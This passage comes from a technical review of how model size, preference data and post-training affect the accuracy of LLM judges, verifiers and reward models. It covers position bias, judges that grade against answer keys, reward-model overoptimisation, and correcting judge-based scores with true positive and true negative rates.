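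Flips are more common when the judge can't tell which answer is right. Llama 3.3 70B flipped on 7.7 percent of pairs in MT-Bench and 25.3 percent in JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on under 4 percent in both. Other studies also found that more capable judges flip less often. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the flip rate fell from 32 percent for Qwen3-1.7B to between 12 and 15 percent for several MiniMax models. Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957 across the study's eight judges, though on a single dataset.

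Very small judges can be almost unusable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that when the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters compared two replies on particular attributes, they chose the second about 80 percent of the time, whichever order the replies were in.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in Norman's study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, because it favoured the same position every time. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the preferred answer changes.

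### Grading against an answer key

Small judges look much better in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 8B (which was also one of the judges) answered questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and each judge marked their answers correct or incorrect. The judges worked under a limit of ten tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, and a limit of 8,192 tokens, which left room for reasoning. Each judge gave 64,824 verdicts under each limit it could use.

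| Judge | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |

Increasing a judge's size from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters adds 16 points to the accuracy of its one-word verdicts, while going from 8 to 14 billion adds half a point. When models can reason before giving a verdict, increasing their size beyond 4 billion parameters makes no real difference to accuracy.

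Other families level off at different scores. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.2 percent with ten tokens, while Qwen2.5 7B reached only 77.5 percent. The Qwen2.5 model scored 95.9 percent on mathematics but 58.7 percent on general reasoning, and Laddha and colleagues suspect its maths-heavy training caused the gap.

These raw accuracies make the judges look better than they are. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two students solved 95 and 82 percent of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 89 percent.

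The larger difference from Norman's study is that these judges were given the reference answer along with the question and the student's answer, so for many questions they only had to check whether two numbers or two letters matched. On JudgeBench, the judge has to work out which response is right. Both studies tested Qwen 3 8B, which had 89 percent accuracy in one and 64.5 percent raw agreement in the other. Laddha's team describe judging without a reference as a separate, harder task, which they did not test.

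The answer key probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, because JudgeBench also uses pairs of responses and harder questions. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers from question-answering systems against reference answers, and compared the scores with those of three human annotators. Mixtral 8x22B was last of 21 models on JudgeBench but first of 54 here, with a kappa of 0.813, although it had also written some of the answers. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.283 on JudgeBench and 0.786 here. A model can evidently be good at comparing an answer with a reference but poor at finding the right answer itself.

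Han's results also cover a wider range of sizes than Laddha's.

| Family | Kappa by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.730 (8B), 0.798 (70B), 0.790 (405B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.560 (1B), 0.686 (12B), 0.812 (27B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.532 (7B), 0.753 (32B), 0.785 (72B) |

Kappa rises with size and then levels off near 0.80, about the average kappa between two of the human annotators (0.801). Once a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, this test can't show further improvement, so Llama 3.1 405B might be a better grader than the 70B model in ways that can't be measured with these labels.

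Post-training can matter more than a severalfold difference in size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of the 4-billion-parameter model, scored 0.749, higher than Qwen3 14B at 0.705. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on each token, scored 0.780, almost as high as Qwen2.5 72B.

Laddha's study has an even closer comparison, between two models with 14 billion parameters each. The team asked its judges to rate 80 conversations from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of two much larger models. Phi-4, the best judge at one-word verdicts, had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, which had extra training in reasoning, reached 0.57.

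### Preferences and other judgement calls

Many evaluations have no answer key because their questions have no single right answer. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) gave six sizes of Qwen2.5 the same prompt and 6,500 pairs of chatbot replies. People had already marked each pair as a win for one reply or a tie.

| Parameters | Agreement with people |
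|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% |
| 1.5 billion | 37% |
| 3 billion | 42% |
| 7 billion | 45% |
| 32 billion | 48% |
| 72 billion | 50% |

Agreement rises by 6 or 7 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and hasn't levelled off by 72 billion. But with this prompt, the models below 7 billion parameters are no better than always choosing the longer reply, which gets 42 percent. Random verdicts would get 33 percent.

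Salinas and colleagues then tried 4,480 combinations of model, prompt, output format and temperature (which sets how random the output is). The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the output format. Asking for a score out of ten for each reply worked best. Averaging the verdicts from both orders helped, while asking the judge to explain itself or to write its own answer first reduced agreement.

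Even with good settings, the best judge under 10 billion parameters agreed with people less often than the best large one, 45 percent of the time against 49 percent on new comparisons. These rates are close to those of the 7B and 72B models with the ordinary prompt. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that tuning helps mostly by avoiding bad settings.

Size was a less reliable guide in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), which tested 37 models on eight tasks, such as spotting harmful advice or leaked personal information. Only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer, Qwen2.5 7B, passed the first test of accuracy, even though small models had a lower pass mark. But Gemma 2 27B also failed, while the smaller Qwen2.5 14B was among the best. One person labelled all 534 cases, so the scores partly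 measure agreement with that person's view of what is harmful.

Stronger models don't always help, even where there is room for improvement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines judges of code summaries, code readability and the short notes programmers attach to code changes. The best judges from earlier studies agreed with the human raters less than another human did. Replacing them with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 gave no consistent improvement.

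### Checking answers without a key

A verifier usually has to decide whether an answer is correct without seeing the right one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied when this works, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model solved problems and checked the solutions of all the models, including its own. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The team measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

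Difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate. Verifiers accepted most correct solutions to easy problems but rejected many more correct solutions to hard ones. Their written reasoning shows that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the two answers, so it rejects a correct solution when its own is wrong. In the hard group, 39 percent of false rejections contained such a mistake. The true negative rate, the share of wrong answers rejected, had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

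The true negative rate depended instead on which model had written the answers. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 percent of those written by Qwen3 32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one error. The pattern also held for reasoning models and for Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. Weaker models tend to contradict themselves or make obvious slips, whereas a stronger model often makes one early mistake and then reasons consistently from it, so its solution looks sound.

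This can distort a comparison between tested models. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct answers from both. If it rejects 68 percent of the first model's errors, that model scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 61 percent. If it rejects 17 percent of the second model's errors, that model scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 86.5 percent. The second model appears far better, although both solved the same number of problems.

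The verifier's own ability matters too, but not equally everywhere. Averaged over all problems, models that solved more problems were also better at checking. Zhou's team measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, on which guessing scores 50 percent. When they separated the problems by difficulty, the relationship changed:

- On medium problems, which 40 to 50 percent of attempts solved, checking improved steadily with the verifier's ability.
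- On hard problems, which 10 to 30 percent of attempts solved, it barely improved. In mathematics it levelled off at around 65 percent, and in the other two subjects it was flat.
- On easy problems, which 80 to 90 percent of attempts solved, checking improved steadily until the verifier could solve about 90 percent of them itself, and much faster after that.

To see when a stronger verifier is worth having, the team used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to filter 64 solutions per problem and compared how much keeping only the accepted solutions raised the share that were correct. The two verifiers helped about equally on the easiest problems, where both accept nearly all the correct solutions; on the hardest problems, where neither can judge reliably; and on solutions by strong models, where both miss most of the errors.

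In those cases, however, neither verifier raised the share of correct solutions by more than about 10 percentage points, so this isn't really an argument for small verifiers. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier matches GPT-4o only because both miss the same kinds of error, an evaluator needs a different method, such as an answer key or a program that tests the answer.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its size is unknown. A current frontier model would probably do better on many of these problems. But it would also have to judge solutions from current frontier models, whose errors are presumably harder to spot, so verification may not have become easier overall.

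### The judge's size relative to the generator's

If errors by stronger models are harder to find, perhaps a judge should be large relative to the model it grades. Yilun Zhou and Austin Xu, who also worked on the verifier study, tested this directly with colleagues in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025). The paper introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures whether a judge can improve another model's output. They paired ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for judging, with eight generators of 6.7 to 72 billion. The generator wrote ten answers to each question, and the judge compared them in pairs and picked a winner.

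The score compares the judge's picks with the generator's default answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token:

helpfulness = (judge's picks − default)/(best possible picks − default).

Suppose 60 percent of the default answers are correct, and a perfect judge choosing among the ten could reach 80 percent. A judge whose picks are correct 63 percent of the time has a helpfulness of (63 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.15. A negative score means users would be better off without the judge.

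In mathematics, the judges' helpfulness rose clearly with the ratio of judge size to generator size. An 8-billion-parameter judge paired with a 70-billion-parameter generator made results worse on average. In code, the judges made results worse on average at every ratio, and making them larger didn't help. In instruction following, they helped at every ratio, and the ratio had only a slight effect.

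The good result for instruction following combines two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and IFEval. The judges helped on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo decides which answers are better, but not on IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer followed the instructions. Some of the apparent success may therefore be agreement with GPT-4 Turbo.

The effect of the ratio in mathematics also has two possible sources. The ratio rises when the judge is larger or the generator is smaller, and the verifier study found that smaller, weaker generators make errors that are easier to catch. A plot against the ratio can't separate the two effects. The JETTS leaderboard better isolates the effect of judge size, since it averages each judge over the same tasks. Skywork-Critic scored 0.039 with 8 billion parameters and 0.177 with 70 billion, and SFR-Judge scored 0.035 and 0.171 at the same sizes. Size helped within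 both families, though even the 70-billion-parameter judges captured less than a fifth of the possible improvement.

On RewardBench, the two Skywork judges are only 4 percentage points apart. JETTS suggests the gap is small because RewardBench takes the two replies in a pair from different models, so a judge can often pick the winner by its style. In JETTS, all ten answers come from the same model and look much alike. A small judge that does well on a general benchmark may therefore do badly when choosing between several attempts by one model.

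A larger judge may also be unnecessary. On GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, no judge reliably did better than taking the generator's most common final answer.

### The missing experiment at fixed compute

None of these studies shows how to divide a training budget between model size and data to produce the best judge. That would take an IsoFLOP experiment like Hoffmann's, with judging accuracy in place of loss. With Chinchilla's compute, for example, a developer could train a model with 17.5 billion parameters on 5.6 trillion tokens, one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and one with 280 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. After identical post-training, all three would grade the same answers. The best judge might be the model with the lowest loss, or it might be a larger or smaller one.

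Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that varies a judge's parameters and pretraining tokens at fixed compute. That doesn't prove that none exists. Four studies come fairly close:

- *Mind the Gap* (2024) plots pretraining compute against how much models gain by filtering their own answers, and finds no clear trend for any of three checking methods. With one method, the gain on GSM8K for Qwen-1.5 models was 3.6 points at 7 billion parameters, −1.0 at 32 billion and 6.4 at 72 billion. But each model checks its own work, so the answers change along with the checker.
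- *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does separate parameters from tokens, but it predicts how often models solve problems, not how well they grade.
- *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares models at equal pretraining compute and finds that larger ones generalise no better. It doesn't test judging either.
- *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts. The models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it, and training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no sign of when either ability appeared.

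The last result is a reason to directly measure how well each model judges in such an experiment. If the ability to check an answer can appear without any visible change in loss, the model with the lowest loss might not be the best at checking answers.

Released model families can't show whether larger models judge better at equal compute, because their larger members usually had more training compute too. Alibaba trained every size of Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the 14-billion-parameter model took 23 times as much compute as the 0.6-billion one. With the smaller model's compute, it would have had only 1.5 trillion tokens. The rise from 67.9 to 89.5 percent in Laddha's study is therefore the combined effect of more parameters and more compute, and it doesn't show how the larger model would have done with 1.5 trillion tokens.

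The Llama 3 family has the same problem. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a scaling law to estimate that 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens were compute-optimal for its largest budget, close to the 405 billion parameters of the model it built. Meta heavily overtrained the 70-billion-parameter model, which took about a sixth as much compute as the larger one. The two judges therefore differ in parameters, compute and tokens-per-parameter ratio. Their post-training may differ too, and the Qwen3 4B update shows how much that can matter.

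Comparing models from different families can sometimes equalise compute, but their training data usually differ. Pythia 2.8B and Cerebras-GPT 6.7B are a rare exception, since their developers trained both on the Pile with almost the same compute. However, both average about 51 percent on common-sense questions and would probably be useless as judges.

The main practical obstacle to a fixed-compute study of judging is the amount of compute required. Small training runs are enough to measure loss, but a study of judging would need several runs large enough to produce models that can grade at all. Hoffmann's largest IsoFLOP budget was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. By the 6ND formula, training Qwen3 0.6B took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOPs, over 40 times as much, and the model still got almost a third of its one-word verdicts wrong when given the answer key.

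## Training a dedicated evaluator: model size and preference data

Fine-tuning a reward model takes little compute when the base model is already pretrained, so several teams have varied its size and the number of preference comparisons. Their results are the closest thing to a scaling law for evaluators.

### From base model to reward model

The layer that produces a reward model's score has only 8,192 weights in a model as wide as Chinchilla, and the rest of the model comes from the base language model. Most builders fine-tune all the parameters, but this isn't essential. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps the base frozen and trains only the scoring layer.

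*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual loss for a pair of replies, one chosen and one rejected, from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a strength p and says that item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r gives

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))),

and the loss on the pair is −ln P. If the chosen reply scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. A lead of 3 points brings it down to 0.05, according to a list of such values in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

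The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 0.8 on one prompt can't be compared with 0.8 on another. This matters when averaging a reward model's scores over a test set.

Like pretraining loss, this loss has a floor. If people prefer one reply in a pair 70 percent of the time, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.61 on that pair, not far below the 0.69 a model would get by giving both replies the same score.

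### Why Hoffmann's split does not carry over

The trade-off between parameters and training tokens in Hoffmann et al. exists because both use the same compute budget. A reward model starts from a base model that someone else has already trained, and choosing a larger base doesn't reduce the number of preference comparisons available for training.

Preference comparisons are usually scarcer than compute when training an evaluator. Fine-tuning even a 72-billion-parameter model on 100,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each takes only about 30 chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A person labelling those comparisons at one per minute would need almost 1,700 hours.

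More compute doesn't make up for a shortage of preference labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that one pass gave the best results when training Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a reward model.

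*WebGPT* (2021) gives an early estimate of how model size and preference data affect a reward model's accuracy. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percent, and doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.4 percent. By those figures, doubling the data improves accuracy about as much as making the model 20 times larger. The trend for size was noisy, though, and newer results show a smaller advantage for data.

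### Forum votes as preference data

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on base size, *WorldPM*. They took questions from the StackExchange forums and paired answers with different net vote counts, which gave them 15 million comparisons, or about 30 billion tokens, without having to pay annotators. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through the data. Training the largest took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, 2 percent of Chinchilla's training compute.

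The team measured Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets of three types, with different results for each:

- **Planted flaws.** The worse reply contains an inserted factual error, or is well written but off-topic or incomplete. Loss fell as a power law with more training data at all three sizes.
- **Objective answers.** One reply is correct and the other isn't, in coding, mathematics, knowledge questions or following precise instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The 72-billion model improved on all six.
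- **Subjective preferences.** The labels come from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4. Loss levelled off early or even rose with more data. The smallest model was clearly worse than the others, but the 7-billion and 72-billion models were about equal.

Wang's team suspect that style explains the last result. Many people, and GPT-4, favour long, heavily formatted replies. The reward model starts with the same bias and gradually loses it. Early in training, it was right on 82 percent of the forum pairs in which the better answer was longer, but on only 57 percent of those in which it was shorter. Its accuracy on the latter pairs then rose steadily, while its accuracy on the former stayed about the same. If the test labels are still biased towards longer answers, a model that has lost that bias will look worse.

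To test this, the team added a correction for length, lists, headers and bold text to the model's scores, and fitted its weight separately on each test set. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. This supports the explanation with respect to model size.

Style doesn't explain why the loss on the trained annotators' labels didn't fall with more data, because correcting for style barely changed the results on those labels. Wang and colleagues leave the cause open, but they suspect that forum voters and the test annotators disagree about more than style, which seems likely. When they used the reward models to pick the best of 256 replies, results on Arena Hard, whose grading prompt asks for concise answers, kept improving up to 10 million training comparisons. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't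 ask for conciseness, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million.

Results in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also suggest that the flat trend comes from this training data rather than from subjective preferences in general. The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on the same 26 million comparisons, some labelled by people using search engines and other tools, and the rest labelled or filtered by language models. Accuracy at predicting Chatbot Arena users' choices rose with every step in size, from 65.3 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 67.6 at 1.7 billion, 69.5 at 4 billion and 70.6 at 8 billion. The gains get smaller, however, and the series stops at about the size where Wang's two larger models begin.

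### Size against data on the same tests

Wang's team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on three public preference datasets without the forum stage, which allows a direct comparison between using a larger base and using more data. The scores are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, after correcting for style.

| Base | Comparisons | Human preferences | Mathematics | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
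| 7 billion | 7,000 | 63.3 | 71.0 | 63.6 |
| 7 billion | 100,000 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 65.6 |
| 7 billion | 800,000 | 66.2 | 79.0 | 68.0 |
| 72 billion | 7,000 | 64.8 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| 72 billion | 100,000 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 72.4 |
| 72 billion | 800,000 | 68.1 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

The small base model trained on 800,000 comparisons does better on human preferences and mathematics than the large one trained on 100,000. But it does worse on knowledge questions than even the large one trained on 7,000, presumably because comparisons can't supply facts that the base model never learned.

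For human preferences, doubling the base model's size and doubling the data each add about half a point here, which is very different from the WebGPT figures. This is a rough estimate because the three datasets differ in source and quality as well as size.

The quality of preference data can matter as much as its quantity or the size of the model. Wang's team trained the 7-billion-parameter base model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Accuracy on RMB, a general benchmark for reward models, was 76.7 percent with StackExchange data, 66.1 with Quora and 59.5 with Reddit. Liu's 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 percent over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The newer base model may have helped, but Liu's model is so small that the curated data probably accounts for most of its performance.

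The forum stage also helps prepare a model for fine-tuning when labels are scarce. After fine-tuning on 7,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 77.2 percent on mathematics with the forum stage and 69.9 percent without it. The higher score is close to the 79.4 percent the model reached with 800,000 comparisons and no forum stage.

### A scaling law for reward-model pretraining

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method for training a reward model mostly without preference labels. The reward model is given a prompt and two answers, and learns to give a higher score when both came from the same language model. Generating this data takes only compute. A short fine-tuning stage on human rankings follows. The trained reward model then scores each answer by how well it matches a reference answer.

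The team trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted two laws for the loss on held-out pairs:

L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425),

L = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342).

Increasing parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 9 percent, and increasing optimally allocated compute tenfold reduces it by 8 percent. Both fits have an R² of about 0.99, but neither includes an irreducible loss term, so they can't hold indefinitely.

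If we ignore any irreducible loss and use the same algebra as for the Chinchilla law, the two exponents imply that the best model size grows as C^(0.0342/0.0425), or about C^0.80. That is close to Kaplan's 0.73 and far from Hoffmann's 0.5. Dou's team don't draw this conclusion, and it would be unwise to size a model by it. Kaplan's exponent also came from small models, and most of it was an artefact of how the team counted the models' parameters and trained them.

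The released POLAR models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters and start from pretrained base models. Preference tests can evidently miss the effect of such a size difference. The two predicted human preferences about equally well, but their results differed when the team used them as reward models to train other models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.4 percent over 20 benchmarks before training, 52.7 after training with the smaller reward model and 56.3 with the larger. For two of the other three models trained this way, the gap between the reward models was only about half a point.

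Training with a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model brought the same Llama model to only 49.6 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because only POLAR had reference answers. In an ablation on a different model, adding references to an ordinary 1.8-billion-parameter reward model raised the average by 1.9 points, and adding POLAR's pretraining raised it by another 3.2.

### Reward models that write out their reasoning

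A generative reward model keeps its base model's normal output layer and writes a verdict in words. It works like a prompted judge but has been trained to judge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to do this in two stages. They first trained the models to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The reward model solves a maths or coding problem itself before comparing the replies, and for a chat question it first writes a list of criteria.

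The average score over three benchmarks rose from 73.9 percent at 7 billion parameters to 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. Training also helped the larger models more. In a separate test on a 14-billion-parameter model, increasing the reasoning limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens also raised accuracy.

Chen's team contrast this with ordinary scalar reward models, which output only a score. On the same benchmarks, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 73.9 percent and its 20-billion-parameter model 73.6 percent, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 77.5 percent and its 27-billion-parameter model 73.8 percent.

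These examples are weaker than they look, because the InternLM2 gap is too small to mean anything and Skywork built its two models on different bases, Llama and Gemma. When Liu and colleagues tested the updated Skywork models on seven benchmarks, the order reversed, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 71.2 percent against 69.1 percent for the 8-billion one. The examples show that size is a poor way to choose between finished reward models, but they don't show that a larger base is useless when the data stays the same.

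Scalar and generative models may still differ in how much they gain from size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models are better than generative ones at 7 or 8 billion parameters but improve little up to 70 billion, while generative models improve a lot between 7 and 32 billion. A likely reason is that a larger model reasons better, but a scalar model cannot write its reasoning down. However, that comparison also mixes models with different training data, and the table above shows a scalar model gaining 7 to 11 points on knowledge questions from a larger base model.

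### Optimising against the score

A reward model that only grades a fixed set of answers can be wrong now and then without much harm. Its errors matter more when somebody generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, or trains a model to score higher, because both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. Eventually the answers get worse while the score keeps rising, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

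The researchers avoided paying for human labels by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

Their measure of how hard they had optimised is the KL divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For picking the best of n answers, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was

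d × (α − β × d) for the best of n,

d × (α − β × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α sets how fast the true quality improves at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). A larger proxy has a smaller β. If β halves and α stays the same, the maximum gain doubles and occurs at four times the KL divergence. For example, a peak at 19 samples would move to about 8,100.

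The coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each doubling helped by a similar amount. The effect of data was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether the loss came from size or from data. If that holds, a builder could use validation loss to compare spending on a larger proxy with spending on more data.

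Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing law for data. They treat the problem as picking the best of many random draws. The best of n draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is on average about σ × √(2 ln n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a share p is relevant to any one prompt, so the comparisons can't reveal anything better than the best of about 2pM draws. The KL divergence K sets a separate limit. Together,

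gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The gain therefore grows as √(min(ln M, K)), so the largest useful n in best-of-n sampling grows with the amount of preference data, at a rate between √M and M. Sampling more answers than that brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

The team tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gain from up to 8,192 samples per prompt and fitted a + b × √(ln M). With noiseless labels, R² was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97 at the three sizes. A law in √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.80 at the smallest size. A law in ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), and the data don't distinguish between them at 0.6 billion parameters.

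More data therefore always helps, but slowly. Going from 6,000 comparisons to 60,000 adds 87 percent as much as going from 600 to 6,000 did, and going from 60,000 to 600,000 adds 79 percent as much as that first increase. Model size doesn't appear in the law. A larger proxy can change a and b, but the slow growth with data had the same form at all three sizes. Neither study gives a formula for the best combination of size and data at a given cost.

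The experiment is hard to apply directly because Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000. A builder who collected one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts would have far more variety for the same number of labels, and might see a different curve. They also imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing samples instead of training a model. In both studies the labels come from a reward model, so the results don't reflect the mistakes of human annotators, such as preferring an answer because it is long.

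## Choosing an evaluator within a budget

Published comparisons can narrow the list of candidate judges, but they can't settle the choice, because the same judge can do well on one grading task and badly on another. A researcher needs a measurement from the real task:

1. Have people mark a random sample of each tested model's answers as correct or incorrect.
2. Run every candidate judge on those answers, and calculate its true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) separately for each tested model.
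3. Use these rates to correct the share of all answers that the judge accepts.
4. Compare what each judge would cost at the precision the evaluation needs, including the cost of the human labels.

Trying another judge requires only collecting its verdicts on the same answers, because the existing labels still apply to them. Each new tested model needs new labels because it produces new answers.

### Correcting the score

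Let p be the true share of correct answers and q the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a fraction TPR of the correct answers and a fraction 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (TPR + TNR − 1) + 1 − TNR, and therefore

p = (q + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate a disease's prevalence from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

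Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge has a TPR of 90 percent and a TNR of 70 percent. The judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60 percent of the answers, and the correction recovers the true rate, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50 percent. If 90 percent of the answers were correct, the same judge would accept 84 percent. Its raw score is too high for models below 75 percent and too low for models above it, so a real gap of 40 points between two models shrinks to 24.

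The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. A small J makes the correction sensitive to measurement error. The verifier described earlier accepted 90 percent of two models' correct answers but rejected 68 percent of one model's errors and 17 percent of the other's. The correction recovers both models' true score of 50 percent. But J for the second model is only 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the share of answers accepted moves its corrected score by about 14 points.

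The correction also applies only to the average. It can't identify which accepted answers are wrong, so it doesn't help someone who uses a judge to pick the best of several outputs. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) found that a poor judge leads to the same overoptimisation that Gao's team saw with reward models. They found this both in a simple regression model and with small language models on school maths problems.

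### When a cheaper judge is the better buy

If we know the error rates exactly, the standard error of the corrected score after n judgments is

√(q(1 − q)/n)/J.

Suppose two judges grade a tested model with p = 0.5. One is right 95 percent of the time on both correct and wrong answers, so its J is 0.9. The other is right 80 percent of the time on both, so its J is 0.6. Both accept half the answers, so the weaker judge needs (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25 times as many items for equal precision.

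A standard error of 2 points requires 772 items with the better judge and 1,736 with the weaker one, which is right 80 percent of the time. If the better judge costs 10 cents a verdict and the weaker one costs 1 cent, the totals are $77 and $17. Even a perfect judge would need 625 items, so under these assumptions no judge is worth more than 2.8 times the price of the weaker one.

The weaker judge's advantage depends on having plenty of cheap items, and a benchmark with 800 questions can't supply 1,736. The tested model also has to produce the extra answers, and once an answer costs more than about 6 cents, the better judge is cheaper overall. An answer from an AI agent that works for an hour will usually cost far more than that.

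### An unnoticed change in error rates

Now suppose the researcher uses the weaker judge on a stronger tested model, with harder questions, so that p is again 0.5. Stronger models' errors tend to be harder to detect, and the judge's TNR falls from 80 to 65 percent without anyone noticing. It accepts 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 57.5 percent of the answers. Correcting with the old rates gives

(0.575 + 0.80 − 1)/0.60 = 62.5 percent,

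when the truth is 50. The correction has made things worse, since the raw score was only 7.5 points too high.

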